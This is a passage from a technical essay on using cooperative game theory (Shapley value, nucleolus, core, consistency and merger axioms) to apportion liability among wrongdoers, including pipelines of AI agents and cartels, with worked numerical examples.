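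The ordinary nucleolus does not satisfy this weaker axiom. Neither does the rule that chooses the most equal core division. This follows from *Monotonicity of Social Optima With Respect to Participation Constraints* (Hougaard, Keiding and Østerdal, 2002), which proves that with three or more agents, no rule that maximises a smooth, strictly concave measure of social welfare over the core can be monotonic in the total. Suppose A and B would have caused a harm of 9 without C, A and C would have caused 9 without B, and all three caused 12. No other coalition would have caused any harm. The shares of B and C can then be at most 3 each, so the most equal core division is 6, 3 and 3. If the total had been 13, B and C could have had shares of up to 4 each, and the most equal core division would have been 5, 4 and 4. A's share would have fallen from 6 to 5 because the total harm was greater.

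*On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions* (Tauman and Zapechelnyuk, 2010) gives a four-player example of economic situations in which monotonicity in the total is not appealing. The axiom is harder to object to when dividing blame. If only D(N) rises, the extra harm required a fault by every agent, so no agent has a good reason to receive less blame.

A share may reasonably fall when the rest of the table changes as well. In an example adapted from Izquierdo and Rafels, three factories release 1, 2 and 3 tonnes of a pollutant. Each tonne does 1 unit of damage, or 1.5 if the total is at least 5 tonnes, so the total damage is 9. One core division assigns the factories shares of 1, 5 and 3. The first two factories then each release an extra tonne, which raises the damage to 12. Every core division now gives the second factory a share of at most 4.5, although it pollutes more. The first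 and third factories now reach the 5-tonne threshold without it, so the harm it could have prevented has fallen from 5 to 4.5. Coalitional monotonicity allows the lower share because the harm of a coalition without the second factory has risen too.

### Convex games and chains of faults

The conflict disappears if the rule only has to cover convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much harm to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. In these games, the Shapley value is in the core.

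To see why, suppose the agents join one at a time, in any order, and each agent's share is the harm it adds. When a member of a coalition S joins, the agents already present include every member of S that joined earlier. By convexity, the new member adds at least as much harm as it would have added to those earlier members alone. These lower bounds add up to D(S), so the shares of S's members total at least D(S). Every order therefore gives a core division. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, so it satisfies the same inequalities.

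The purchase order is a convex game because no part of the loss is negative. Its faults also form a chain, since each part required one more agent's fault than the part before. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) shows that in such a chain, a full allocation with no negative shares is in the core if, at each link, the agents from that link onwards together bear no more than the harm added from that link onwards. This keeps them from bearing harm that earlier agents had already done without them. C can therefore bear at most 30, and B and C together at most 90.

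Chains also make the Shapley value easy to calculate. If dᵢ is the harm added by the fault of the i-th agent, that agent pays

b(i) = dᵢ/i + dᵢ₊₁/(i + 1) + … + dₙ/n.

For a pipeline of 20 AI agents, an investigator needs 20 figures instead of a table with more than a million entries, but must establish that each fault did harm only because of all the faults before it. If an agent near the end could have caused a loss even with correct input, the faults do not form a simple chain.

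In convex games, the rule that picks the most equal core division satisfies coalitional monotonicity, but the nucleolus does not. With four or more agents, the nucleolus can lower an agent's share even when only the total rises.

The per capita nucleolus avoids that problem but still violates coalitional monotonicity, as Arin shows with a convex game for six agents. All six together cause a harm of 10. Any five that include agent 1 cause 4, and no other coalition causes any harm. The per capita nucleolus assigns 5 to agent 1 and 1 to each of the others. If the harm caused by agents 1 to 5 together rises to 8 and the harm caused by all six rises to 12, agent 1's share falls to about 4.1, although it belongs to both coalitions whose harm rose. Agent 1's Shapley value rises from about 2.3 to 2.8.

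For chains, the Shapley value is the strongest candidate among these rules. It is in the core and satisfies coalitional monotonicity. Unlike the most equal core division, it also satisfies contribution monotonicity.

### Judgments and the weights behind them

In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey apply this theory to tort cases in which several wrongdoers add to the same victim's damage in turn. They call a judgment acceptable if it is in the core of the game of potential damage. They show that weighted Shapley values, with weights for culpability, are acceptable judgments, and that every acceptable judgment is a weighted Shapley value for some choice of weights.

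A lawyer can therefore work out from the shares how culpable the court must have considered each party. The nucleolus of the purchase order implies weights of 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. With those weights, C pays half of the second batch, or $15,000, and A and B pay $7,500 each. A and B split the first batch equally, and A pays the rent. Choosing the nucleolus has the same effect as finding C twice as culpable as either of the others, although the table contains no information about culpability. A court that has made no such finding has a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

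If every party pays something and none pays the most the core allows, exactly one set of relative weights produces those shares. For shares at the edge of the core, some weights are zero or negligible compared with others. For example, weights of 1, 0 and 0 make A pay the full $120,000.

Guillermo Owen noticed in 1968 that raising an agent's weight can lower its share. This happens with two factories that could each have killed the fish. Dehez reports that Monderer, Samet and Shapley later showed that convex games are exactly the games in which it cannot happen.

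A court could also set different proportions for each part of the harm. It might find C mainly to blame for the second batch without changing how A and B split the first. For a chain of 20 agents, this requires 190 proportions instead of 19 relative weights, but it lets the court deal more precisely with an agent that was careless at one point and reasonable at another.

Dehez describes another restriction, under which an earlier agent pays at least as much of each part as a later agent. For the purchase order, A would then pay at least $70,000, its Shapley share, and C at most $10,000. This seems fair if the later agents merely trusted what they received, but it suits a review agent less well, because its job is to find earlier mistakes.

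### Chains that branch

One faulty output often goes to several agents. Suppose A's made-up forecast also went to a staffing agent, E, which did not check it and spent $40,000 on temporary workers. That loss required faults by both A and E but did not involve B or C. It raises the total loss to $160,000.

| Agent | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| A | $90,000 | $87,500 |
| B | $40,000 | $37,500 |
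| C | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| E | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Both rules split the cost of the workers equally between A and E and leave B's and C's shares unchanged. The game is still convex because the new branch only adds another positive part.

Oishi, van der Laan and van den Brink (2022), in *Axiomatic analysis of liability problems with rooted-tree networks in tort law*, study cases in which several sequences of wrongful acts injure one victim. They derive both the nucleolus and the Shapley value from axioms based on tort law, so legal principles alone do not favour either. In an earlier working paper, *An Axiomatic Analysis of Joint Liability Problems with Rooted-Tree Structure*, they prove that the nucleolus is the only scheme that meets three of these axioms. Two set lower and upper bounds on what each wrongdoer pays. The third, a form of consistency, requires related cases to have compatible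 results.

### Cartels

Firms in a cartel cause harm by acting at the same time rather than in a chain. Under the European Union's 2014 directive on damages for breaches of competition law, the firms are jointly and severally liable. A firm that has paid can recover contributions from the others according to their "relative responsibility", but the directive gives no formula for calculating it. United States federal antitrust law does not allow such contribution claims.

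Napel and Welter propose the Shapley value for this purpose. In one of their models, identical firms sell different versions of a product. Suppose there are three firms, and each firm's sales depend twice as strongly on its own price as on its two rivals' prices together. If we ignore production costs, their equations give the overcharge that a customer of firm 1 would have paid under smaller cartels.

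| Firms in the cartel | Overcharge on firm 1's product, as a share of the actual overcharge |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 35% |
| 1 and 3 | 35% |
| 2 and 3 | 9% |
| All three | 100% |

Even if firm 1 had stayed out, it would have charged slightly more because its rivals had raised their prices. This game is convex. Firm 1's share can be anywhere from zero to 91 per cent in the core, so the core does little to narrow down the division. Under the Shapley value, firm 1 pays about 42 per cent and the others pay 29 per cent each.

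Napel and Welter prove that in this symmetric model, the firm that sold the product is responsible for between 1/n and half of the overcharge on it. Its share is close to 1/n when the products are nearly interchangeable and approaches half as they become more different. If the firms differ, the seller can bear less responsibility than its rivals. In one example with three firms, two compete closely with each other and only weakly with the third. Each of the two is responsible for 35 per cent of the overcharge on the third firm's product, and the third firm is responsible for 30 per cent.

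Dividing damages by market share is easier but often gives different results. In the symmetric example, each firm has a third of the market, but the seller is responsible for 42 per cent. The differences cancel out if every customer of every identical firm claims, but not if only some do. Napel and Welter also simulated cartels of four firms that differed in size, costs or how closely they competed. They compared several measures based on sales, revenue and profit, and none was reliably close to the Shapley value.

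They think convexity is plausible for cartels that included all the large firms, since the incentive to join probably grew as the cartel did. A court should not assume it in other cases. Shapley shares can still be calculated without convexity, but some group of firms may be able to show that it is paying for more harm than it could have prevented.

### Extra checks and extra sources of error

Whether a pipeline of AI agents gives a convex game depends partly on what its designers duplicate. If the company had used two review agents, either of which could have stopped the second batch, that batch would have required faults by A, B and both reviewers. Its cost would still be a single positive part, so the game would remain convex and the Shapley value would still be in the core.

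Duplicating the source of the error has the opposite effect. Suppose two research agents, A1 and A2, had each sent B the same false forecast, and either forecast would have been enough to cause every later loss. A1 alone would have caused the $30,000 warehouse rent, so it must pay at least that much. But A2, B and C would have caused the full $120,000 without A1, so A1 must pay nothing. The core is therefore empty. The Shapley value charges each research agent $27,500, B $52,500 and C $12,500. Each research agent's operator can object that an accurate forecast from its own agent would have saved nothing. Any full allocation that answered this objection for both operators would have to charge B and C for the warehouse rent, in which they had no part.

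## Consistency when some agents have settled their share

The operators of AI agents may not all settle at the same time. Suppose a different firm operates each agent behind the faulty purchase order, and C's operator pays its share and leaves the dispute. The operators of A and B then apply the same rule to the rest of the loss. The consistency axiom requires each of them to pay what it would have paid if all three had settled together. ("Blackstone consistency" is a different idea, which concerns uncertain evidence.)

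Without consistency, an operator can gain by waiting to settle. Under the rule that scales down avoidable harms, A owes $60,000, B $45,000 and C $15,000. Once C's operator has paid, $105,000 of harm remains to be divided. B would have caused none of it without A, so A's avoidable harm is now the full $105,000. A would have caused $30,000 of it without B, so B's avoidable harm is $75,000. Scaled down to total $105,000, A's share is $61,250 and B's is $43,750. B's operator therefore saves $1,250 by settling after C's, and A's operator pays $1,250 more.

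### Two definitions of what remains

Applying a rule again to the remaining agents requires a new harm game, which game theorists call a reduced game. Its total is clearly the loss minus what the set T of departed agents paid. The other entries are less clear, because the departed agents' faults remain after they settle. Two definitions of these entries are common.

Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, combine each remaining coalition with all the departed agents. They then deduct what the rule would charge the departed agents in that smaller case:

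D′(S) = D(S with T) − T's total share if only the agents in S and T were at fault.

Davis and Maschler's definition, from 1965, combines the coalition with whichever departed agents make its entry largest, and deducts their final shares:

D′(S) = the largest value of D(S with R) − b(R), where R is any subset of T, including the empty one.

This formula applies to every coalition except the one containing all the remaining agents, whose entry is D(N) − b(T).

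When only two agents remain, the Shapley value and the nucleolus both charge each agent its own entry plus half of what is left over. The table shows the result, in thousands of dollars, after C leaves.

| | Hart and Mas-Colell, C pays its Shapley share of 10 | Davis and Maschler, C pays its nucleolus share of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for A | 30 − 0 = 30 | The larger of 30 and 30 − 15, which is 30 |
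| Entry for B | 0 − 0 = 0 | The larger of 0 and 0 − 15, which is 0 |
| Entry for A and B | 120 − 10 = 110 | 120 − 15 = 105 |
| A pays | 30 + 80/2 = 70 | 30 + 75/2 = 67.5 |
| B pays | 0 + 80/2 = 40 | 0 + 75/2 = 37.5 |

Each rule passes its own consistency test. In this example, the results differ only because C paid a different amount under each rule. A's entry is the same under both definitions, and so is B's. The definitions themselves give different results if B's operator settles first.

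| B pays | Definition | Entry for A | Entry for A and C | A then pays | C then pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (Shapley) | Hart and Mas-Colell | 60 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 40 (Shapley) | Davis and Maschler | 50 | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| 37.5 (nucleolus) | Hart and Mas-Colell | 60 | 82.5 | 71.25 | 11.25 |
| 37.5 (nucleolus) | Davis and Maschler | 52.5 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 15 |

C's own entry is zero in every row. A and B would have caused a harm of 90 without C. Hart and Mas-Colell's definition reduces this by 30, B's share in a case involving only A and B. Davis and Maschler's definition reduces it by B's final share. Only the first and last rows reproduce the shares the rule originally gave A and C.

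### Why the first definition leads to the Shapley value

*The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) states the theorem that a rule is both consistent, under Hart and Mas-Colell's definition, and standard for two agents if and only if it is the Shapley value. A rule is "standard for two agents" if it divides two-agent cases in the way just described. The theorem does not assume full allocation, which follows from these two conditions.

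The purchase order example shows why no other rule is possible. Under a standard rule, A pays 60 and B pays 30 when only those two are at fault. When only A and C are at fault, A pays 30 and C pays nothing. Without A, B and C pay nothing. After C leaves, the entries for A and B are therefore 30 and 0. A standard rule keeps this difference, so A must pay 30 more than B. After B leaves, the entries for A and C are 60 and 0, so A must pay 60 more than C. Since the total is 120, the shares must be 70, 40 and 10. The same argument extends the result from smaller cases to larger ones.

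*A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* (Driessen, 1991) gives a version that replaces the standard division with two conditions that are more basic, symmetry and covariance. Covariance means that changing the currency converts every share at the same rate, and that if an agent separately causes some extra harm, its share rises by that amount. With two agents, we can therefore set aside the harm each would have caused alone. The agents are symmetric in what remains, so they split it equally.

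Consistency would be a weak requirement without such conditions. Equal division is consistent under both definitions because it splits the remaining total equally and ignores the other entries.

### The potential

Hart and Mas-Colell discovered their form of consistency through the potential, a single number P for each coalition. The empty coalition has a potential of zero, and an agent's share is the amount by which the potential falls when that agent is removed. Requiring these shares to add up to the harm fixes every potential:

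P(S) = [D(S) + the sum of P(S without i) over all agents i in S] / |S|.

For the purchase order, P(A) is 30, and P(B) and P(C) are zero. The formula then gives P(AB) = (90 + 30 + 0)/2 = 60, P(AC) = 30 and P(BC) = 0. For all three agents,

P(ABC) = (120 + 60 + 30 + 0)/3 = 70.

A's share is 70 − P(BC) = 70, B's is 70 − P(AC) = 40 and C's is 70 − P(AB) = 10. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that only one potential exists and that it always gives the Shapley value.

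The potential also explains why the Shapley value is consistent. Under their definition, the entry for a coalition S is the sum of the shares its members would bear if only they and the departed agents T had been at fault. Each share is a difference between two potentials, so the potential of S in the reduced game is P(S with T) − P(T). Subtracting P(T) from every potential does not change the differences, so the remaining agents' shares stay the same.

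A related property, balanced contributions, may appeal more to the parties. It requires that any two agents' faults add the same amount to each other's share. Here each adds 10, since A would have paid 60 instead of 70 if C had done its job, and C would have paid nothing instead of 10 if A had done its job. Roger Myerson proved in 1980 that only the Shapley value satisfies both balanced contributions and full allocation. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, consider balanced contributions a statement about fairness in a way that additivity is not.

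### Sobolev's and Peleg's theorems

Sobolev proved a corresponding theorem for the prenucleolus, which is the nucleolus without Schmeidler's restriction. As Driessen states it, the prenucleolus is the only fully allocating rule that satisfies covariance, symmetry and consistency under Davis and Maschler's definition. Symmetry here means that renaming the agents does not change their shares.

Sobolev also found another definition that leads to the Shapley value. Under this definition, a departed agent joins one of the remaining agents at random. If it joins a member of S, S's entry includes the harm the departed agent adds, minus that agent's final share. Otherwise S's entry is unchanged. After C leaves with a share of 10, A's average entry is (30 − 10)/2 + 30/2 = 25, B's is −5, and their joint entry is 110. The standard division again gives A 70 and B 40. This method doesn't require applying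 the rule to a smaller case, but an entry of −5 is hard to interpret when entries represent harm.

Bezalel Peleg's theorem concerns the core, which is a set of divisions instead of a single one. For harm games whose core is not empty, the core is the only solution that meets these four conditions:

- It always contains at least one full allocation.
- No agent pays less than the harm it would have caused alone.
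- If one division is acceptable for one harm game and another is acceptable for a second, their sum is acceptable for the two games added together.
- If a division is acceptable, the remaining agents' shares are acceptable in Davis and Maschler's reduced game.

The core meets the last condition because any coalition S and any group R of departed agents must together bear at least D(S with R). Once R has borne b(R), S must bear at least D(S with R) − b(R). Davis and Maschler's definition uses the largest of these minimums.

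Conversely, a full allocation is in the core if every pair of agents has shares in the core of the pair's own reduced game. Suppose a coalition S bears less blame than D(S). Take one member i of S and one agent j outside it. In their reduced game, i's entry is at least D(S) minus the total share of the rest of S. That difference is more than i's share, so the allocation fails for that pair. With 20 agents, there are only 190 pairs to check, but calculating one entry can require comparing 2¹⁸, or 262,144, sets of other agents.

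Driessen describes an intuitive use of Davis and Maschler's definition in bankruptcy. Suppose a bankrupt operator has $200,000 and owes three victims $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000. A group of victims is certain to get whatever is left after everyone else's claims are paid in full. The nucleolus gives the three victims $50,000, $75,000 and $75,000. If the first two divide their combined $125,000 again, the second is sure of $25,000, because the first can claim only $100,000. Splitting the remaining $100,000 equally gives them the same payments as before. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed that only the nucleolus is consistent in this way for every pair. The Shapley value would give the first victim about $33,300 and the second about $83,300, but if they divided their combined amount by the same method, the first would get $50,000.

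### When consistency conflicts with the core

The reduced game has other definitions. The projection definition leaves the departed agents out, so each remaining coalition keeps its old entry and only the total changes. The complement definition adds all the departed agents to every coalition, then deducts those agents' final shares. *Path monotonicity, consistency and axiomatizations of some weighted solutions* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2019) connects each definition with a different rule or family of rules. With equal weights, the shares for the purchase order are as follows, in thousands of dollars.

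| Definition | Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell | Shapley value | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Davis and Maschler | Nucleolus | 67.5 | 37.5 | 15 |
| Projection | Harm caused alone, plus an equal share of the rest | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Complement | Avoidable harm, minus an equal share of the excess | 80 | 50 | −10 |

The last rule starts from avoidable harms of 120, 90 and 30. Their sum exceeds the loss by 120, so the rule subtracts 40 from each. This gives C a share of −10, so C receives 10 even though it was negligent.

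Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2017), in *Rationality, aggregate monotonicity and consistency in cooperative games*, asked which of these axioms a rule can combine if it covers all harm games and always chooses a single division. They require the division to be in the core whenever the core is not empty. They found three conflicts:

- The core condition conflicts with consistency under the projection definition.
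- It conflicts with consistency under the complement definition.
- It conflicts with consistency under Davis and Maschler's definition if the rule must also be monotonic in the total.

Three agents are enough to show the conflict with the projection definition. Suppose a harm of 1 required a fault by A and a fault by at least one of B and C. Only A could have prevented the harm by itself, so the only division in the core charges A for the whole harm. If C leaves after paying nothing, the projection definition assigns 0 to A alone, 0 to B alone and 1 to the two together. Consistency then requires A to pay 1 and B to pay nothing.

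Now suppose the harm required a fault by B and a fault by at least one of A and C. B must then bear all the blame. After C leaves, the two-agent table is the same as before, but now B must bear 1 and A nothing. No rule can give both divisions for the same table. The projection definition discards the fact that C could have replaced one agent but not the other.

A similar argument works for the complement definition. Suppose A or C alone would have caused a harm of 1, B alone none, and any two agents 1, while all three together caused 2. The only core division charges A and C 1 each. Once C has paid, the table for A and B again shows zero for each alone and 1 for both together, and A must pay the 1. If A and B had switched roles, the table would be the same, but B would have to pay.

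In the third conflict, any two of the conditions can hold together, but not all three. The nucleolus satisfies the core condition and Davis and Maschler's consistency. Equal division is consistent and monotonic in the total. The per capita nucleolus satisfies the core condition and is monotonic in the total. Young's theorem already shows that no rule satisfying the core condition can satisfy coalitional monotonicity. Adding consistency also rules out monotonicity in the total, which is a much weaker requirement.

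The conflict does not arise in convex games. The Dutta–Ray rule, which picks the most equal core division, satisfies even coalitional monotonicity in these games. *Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games* (2021) shows that the rule is also consistent when all but two agents leave, under both Hart and Mas-Colell's definition and Davis and Maschler's. If B leaves the purchase order case after settling its share of 45, both definitions give A an entry of 45 and C an entry of zero, with 75 left to divide. The most equal core division is still 45 for A and 30 for C.

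This does not contradict the uniqueness theorems, because the Dutta–Ray rule violates covariance, as the higher warehouse rent showed by raising B's share.

Other fairness axioms also restrict how consistency can be defined. *Consistency, weak fairness and the Shapley value* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2020) combines the dummy player property with a weak version of the fairness axiom. The full version requires two agents' shares to change by the same amount when someone adds a harm game in which the two are symmetric. Adding a weak form of Hart and Mas-Colell's consistency to these axioms leads to the Shapley value, but for many other forms of consistency, no rule satisfies all the axioms.

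### Which definition suits blame

In games about gains, a reduced game describes what the remaining players could still do, so it makes sense to let them choose partners among those who have left. Agents that have already caused a harm have no such choice. Payment by B's operator doesn't change the fact that B ordered the components without checking the forecast.

The projection definition therefore fits blame poorly. After B settles, it gives A an entry of 30, as if B had checked the forecast. The complement definition keeps B's fault in every entry but deducts B's final share even where the deduction makes no sense. B and C would have caused no harm without A, yet C's entry becomes 0 − 50 = −50, because the definition credits C with B's whole share of a loss that A started.

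After B pays 37.5, Davis and Maschler's definition counts B's fault in A's entry, which is 90 − 37.5 = 52.5, but not in C's entry, which is zero. The entries make sense as a list of outstanding objections, though they would be a strange account of what happened. A and B would have caused a harm of 90 without C, and B has paid only 37.5, so C's operator can insist that A pay at least 52.5. The definition suits a dispute in which the payments are final and the parties care mainly about the core.

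Hart and Mas-Colell's definition keeps the departed agents' faults in every entry and deducts only what those agents would owe for that entry's harm. This makes it the best fit for dividing blame by what the agents did. But it relies on the shares the rule itself assigns in smaller cases, so it cannot by itself persuade anyone who doubts the rule. *Value-free reductions* (Pérez-Castrillo and Sun, 2021) addresses this circularity by defining reductions without reference to any rule. It derives several of them, including a version of Hart and Mas-Colell's, from properties of the reductions themselves.

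This definition also allows differences in culpability. With weights of 1 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, the weighted Shapley value charged $51,000, $63,000 and $6,000. After C pays its $6,000, the entries are $30,000 for A, nothing for B and $114,000 for both. A is charged its own $30,000 and the remaining $84,000 is split 1 to 3, so A again owes $51,000 and B $63,000. In 2019, Calleja and Llerena Garrés proved theorems that combine consistency with covariance and path monotonicity, which requires a fixed scheme for dividing any change in the total when the other entries stay the same. With Hart and Mas-Colell's definition of consistency, these axioms yield all the weighted Shapley values, but with Davis and Maschler's they yield only the prenucleolus, which does not allow different weights.

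None of the definitions covers an operator that settles for the wrong amount. Suppose C's operator pays $4,000 instead of its Shapley share of $10,000. If A and B must cover the remaining $116,000, then under the standard division A pays $73,000 and B pays $43,000. Each pays $3,000 more because of a settlement it did not make. The company could instead charge A and B as if C had paid $10,000, and bear the missing $6,000 itself. This seems fairer if the company agreed to the low settlement, and it gives the company a reason to refuse such settlements.

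### Harm that depends on how the others group together

An ordinary harm game has one harm value for each coalition, regardless of how the agents outside it are grouped. But in a market with four firms, the overcharge caused by two colluding firms may depend on whether the other two also collude. Games with externalities therefore give each coalition a separate value for each way of grouping the outsiders.

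Casajus and colleagues extend Hart and Mas-Colell's consistency to these games. When they remove an agent, they give it an equal chance of joining each remaining outsider or staying alone. Suppose agent 4 leaves a game in which agent 1 acts alone while the outsiders, agents 2 and 3, work together. Agent 4 then joins that pair with probability 2/3 and stays alone with probability 1/3. They prove that only one rule is both consistent in this sense and standard for two agents. It averages the entries over all groupings of the outsiders, with probabilities that follow from the same procedure, and then takes the Shapley value. They prove a similar theorem for Sobolev's random-joining definition.

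One of their examples concerns gains from a public good. Each of three players gets 9 alone if the other two cooperate and nothing if they don't, so the average is 4.5. Players 1 and 2 earn 12 as a pair, players 1 and 3 earn 13, and players 2 and 3 earn 14. All three earn 24, which the rule divides into 7.5, 8 and 8.5. If player 1 leaves with 7.5, 16.5 remains for the other two. Player 2's entry is then 12 − 6 = 6 and player 3's is 13 − 6.5 = 6.5, and the standard division again gives them 8 and 8.5.

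Casajus and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Álvarez-Mozos and Ehlers, who extend Davis and Maschler's consistency to games with externalities and obtain a version of the prenucleolus.

Random grouping is a questionable assumption for liability, because a court may have emails showing which firms would have colluded, or logs showing which AI agents exchanged messages. Assigning equal chances would leave that evidence out. In 2010, Dutta and colleagues had already studied other ways of removing an agent and proved consistency theorems for the resulting rules.

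## Merging, splitting and copying agents

All of these rules divide blame among a fixed list of agents. With people and companies the list is usually clear, but with software someone has to choose it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often an ensemble. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a main agent breaks a request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents built by other companies, and argues that liability frameworks still assume a single agent. If even a single model's training rewards one kind of behaviour when it writes code and another when it criticises code, *different senses in which two ais can be the same* suggests that it may be useful to think of the model as two agents.

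### How the count changes the shares

Suppose an investigator of the faulty purchase order counts B and C as one agent. The second batch then required faults by two agents instead of three, so the Shapley value assigns A half of that batch's $30,000 cost instead of a third. A's total share rises from $70,000 to $75,000, and the joint share of B and C falls from $50,000 to $45,000, although no agent behaved differently.

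The same thing happens to any part of a harm that required faults by k agents, including the two that merge. Before the merger, the two together bear 2/k of that part, and afterwards the merged agent bears 1/(k − 1). If the part also required someone else's fault, k is at least 3, so the merger lowers their combined blame when the part is positive and raises it when the part is negative.

Splitting an agent can shift blame to another agent that made no difference to the outcome. Suppose a company pays a false invoice for $120,000 if at least two of three approval keys approve it. Agent X holds two keys, and agent Y, which another firm operates, holds one. Both approve the invoice without reading it. X could have caused the whole loss alone, and Y's approval made no difference, so X pays $120,000 and Y pays nothing. If X's operator had run two agents with one key each, any two of the three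 agents could have caused the loss, so each would pay $40,000. X's operator would save $40,000 and Y's operator would pay that amount instead, although the same three keys approved the same invoice.

Merging agents can raise their total blame even in convex games. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) gives an example in which one agent alone causes a harm of 1, any two cause 3, any three cause 6 and all four cause 9. Two of the agents receive a total blame of 4.5 if they are counted separately and about 4.67 if they are counted as one. An operator therefore has to know the harm game to tell which way of counting its agents gives them less blame.

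Researchers who study voting power know this manipulation well, because a party can divide its votes among several names. In one game in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), a voter with a Shapley share of 1/2 can raise it to 2/3 by splitting into two voters, or lower it to 1/6 by splitting into five. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that splitting cannot raise the combined share of the big voters above twice their proportion of the votes. An operator that wants to avoid blame would care about how far splitting can lower a share, but the paper only conjectures that there is a limit.

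### Copies of a faulty agent

Copying is a special case of splitting in which every new agent can do what the original did. Suppose an operator runs several copies of a faulty agent, and the harm also required a fault by one agent from another firm. The operator's share of the blame depends on how many copies there are and on whether all of them were needed to cause the harm.

| Copies | Shapley value if the harm needed every copy | Shapley value if one copy was enough | Banzhaf index in either case |
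|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 1% |

The second column follows from a formula in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026). If a harm required faults by n agents and one of them splits into k, its total Shapley share grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1).

The third column is more worrying, because running spare copies is common and cheap. In the purchase order, duplicating the research agent lowers its operator's bill from $70,000 to $55,000, and the operators of B and C pay the other $15,000.

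*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) covers games where an agent adds no more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, as with the two factories that could each have killed the fish. Han and colleagues prove that in these games copying an agent never lowers the combined Shapley share of the agent and its copies. As the number of copies grows, that combined share approaches the harm the agent would have caused alone. If one of the factories counted as ten, its operator's share of the harm would rise from 1/2 to 10/11.

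Under the Banzhaf index, a first copy leaves the total unchanged in these games, but further copies push it towards zero. Own avoidable harm falls to zero with the first copy, because removing one copy no longer prevents any harm.

Han and colleagues looked for ways to pay people for data without paying extra for copies. The Banzhaf index meets this requirement, but the Shapley value does not. They also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to what an agent adds to small coalitions, so that copying never raises its total payment. These remedies should not be carried over from data markets to liability. Operators want less blame, so a rule that shrinks the combined share of an agent and its copies would reward them for running more copies of a harmful agent.

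### Why no rule can ignore the count

A rule satisfies collusion neutrality if two agents that start to act as one bear the same total blame as before. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) calls a similar condition for groups of any size "irrelevance of cabals". *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) proves that no rule satisfies collusion neutrality, full allocation and the null player axiom together.

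The false invoice example proves this. Suppose three agents hold one key each, and any two of them together would have caused the loss.

1. If two of the agents merge, the merged agent would have caused the whole loss alone, and the third makes no difference.
2. By the null player axiom the third agent pays nothing, so by full allocation the merged agent pays $120,000.
3. By collusion neutrality, the two agents must also have paid $120,000 between them before they merged.

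This applies to each of the three pairs. In thousands of dollars,

b(1) + b(2) = b(1) + b(3) = b(2) + b(3) = 120.

Adding the three sums counts every agent twice and gives 360. The shares therefore add up to 180, but full allocation requires 120.

The proof doesn't use symmetry, so giving the agents different weights would not help. The problem arises because the three-agent table is the same whichever two agents belong together, so a rule that uses only the table has to treat every pair as if it might merge.

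van den Brink's own definition of collusion differs slightly from a merger. In van den Brink (2009), in *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*, the two colluding agents i and j stay on the list, but neither adds any harm unless both are present. The new table is

Dᵢⱼ(S) = D(S) if S contains both i and j, and D(S without i and j) otherwise.

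Cho and Ju (2016), in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, call this exclusive collusion. They study inclusive collusion, in which each agent brings the other into any coalition it joins, so a coalition with either agent causes as much harm as it would with both.

The difference between the definitions does not affect the proof for the false invoice, because under either one the colluding pair would cause the whole loss without the third agent, and the third agent adds nothing to any coalition. For the purchase order, the definitions give very different results. The table shows the joint share of B and C, in thousands of dollars.

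| How B and C count | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate agents | 50 | 45 |
| One merged agent | 45 | 45 |
| Exclusive collusion | 60 | 45 |
| Inclusive collusion | 30 | 45 |

Under exclusive collusion, the first batch depends on C as well as A and B, so each of the three pays a third of the two batches' $90,000 cost. Under inclusive collusion, either B or C is enough to complete the harm that A began, so A bears most of the blame. Both definitions come from games about gains, where partners can withhold or pool their resources. A plain merger is the better model for blame, because counting the agents differently after the event does not change what their faults caused.

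With plain mergers, the axioms conflict even without the null player axiom. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no rule can satisfy full allocation, ignore the agents' names, and keep agents' combined blame unchanged when they merge or split. Suppose agents 1 and 2 would each cause a harm of 1 alone, and agent 3 would cause 2. Agents 1 and 2 together would cause 4, each of the other pairs would cause 3, and all three would cause 6.

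- Merging agents 1 and 2 gives a table with 4 for the merged agent, 2 for agent 3 and 6 for both. Three identical agents that each cause 2, with no extra harm together, give the same table when two of them merge. Those agents pay 2 each, so agent 3 must pay 2, and agents 1 and 2, which are symmetric, must also pay 2 each.
- Merging agents 2 and 3 instead gives a table with 3, 1 and 6. Four identical agents that each cause 1, and cause 2 extra only if all four are at fault, give the same table when three of them merge. Those agents pay 1.5 each, so agents 2 and 3 must pay 4.5 together. But they pay only 4.

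Core rules do worse. Knudsen and Østerdal show that if such a rule doesn't depend on agents' names, merging sometimes lowers a group's total and sometimes raises it. Suppose a harm required a fault by A and a fault by at least one of B and C. Every core rule then assigns all the blame to A. If B and C count as one agent, that agent and A are symmetric and each gets half the blame, so merging raises B and C's total from zero to half.

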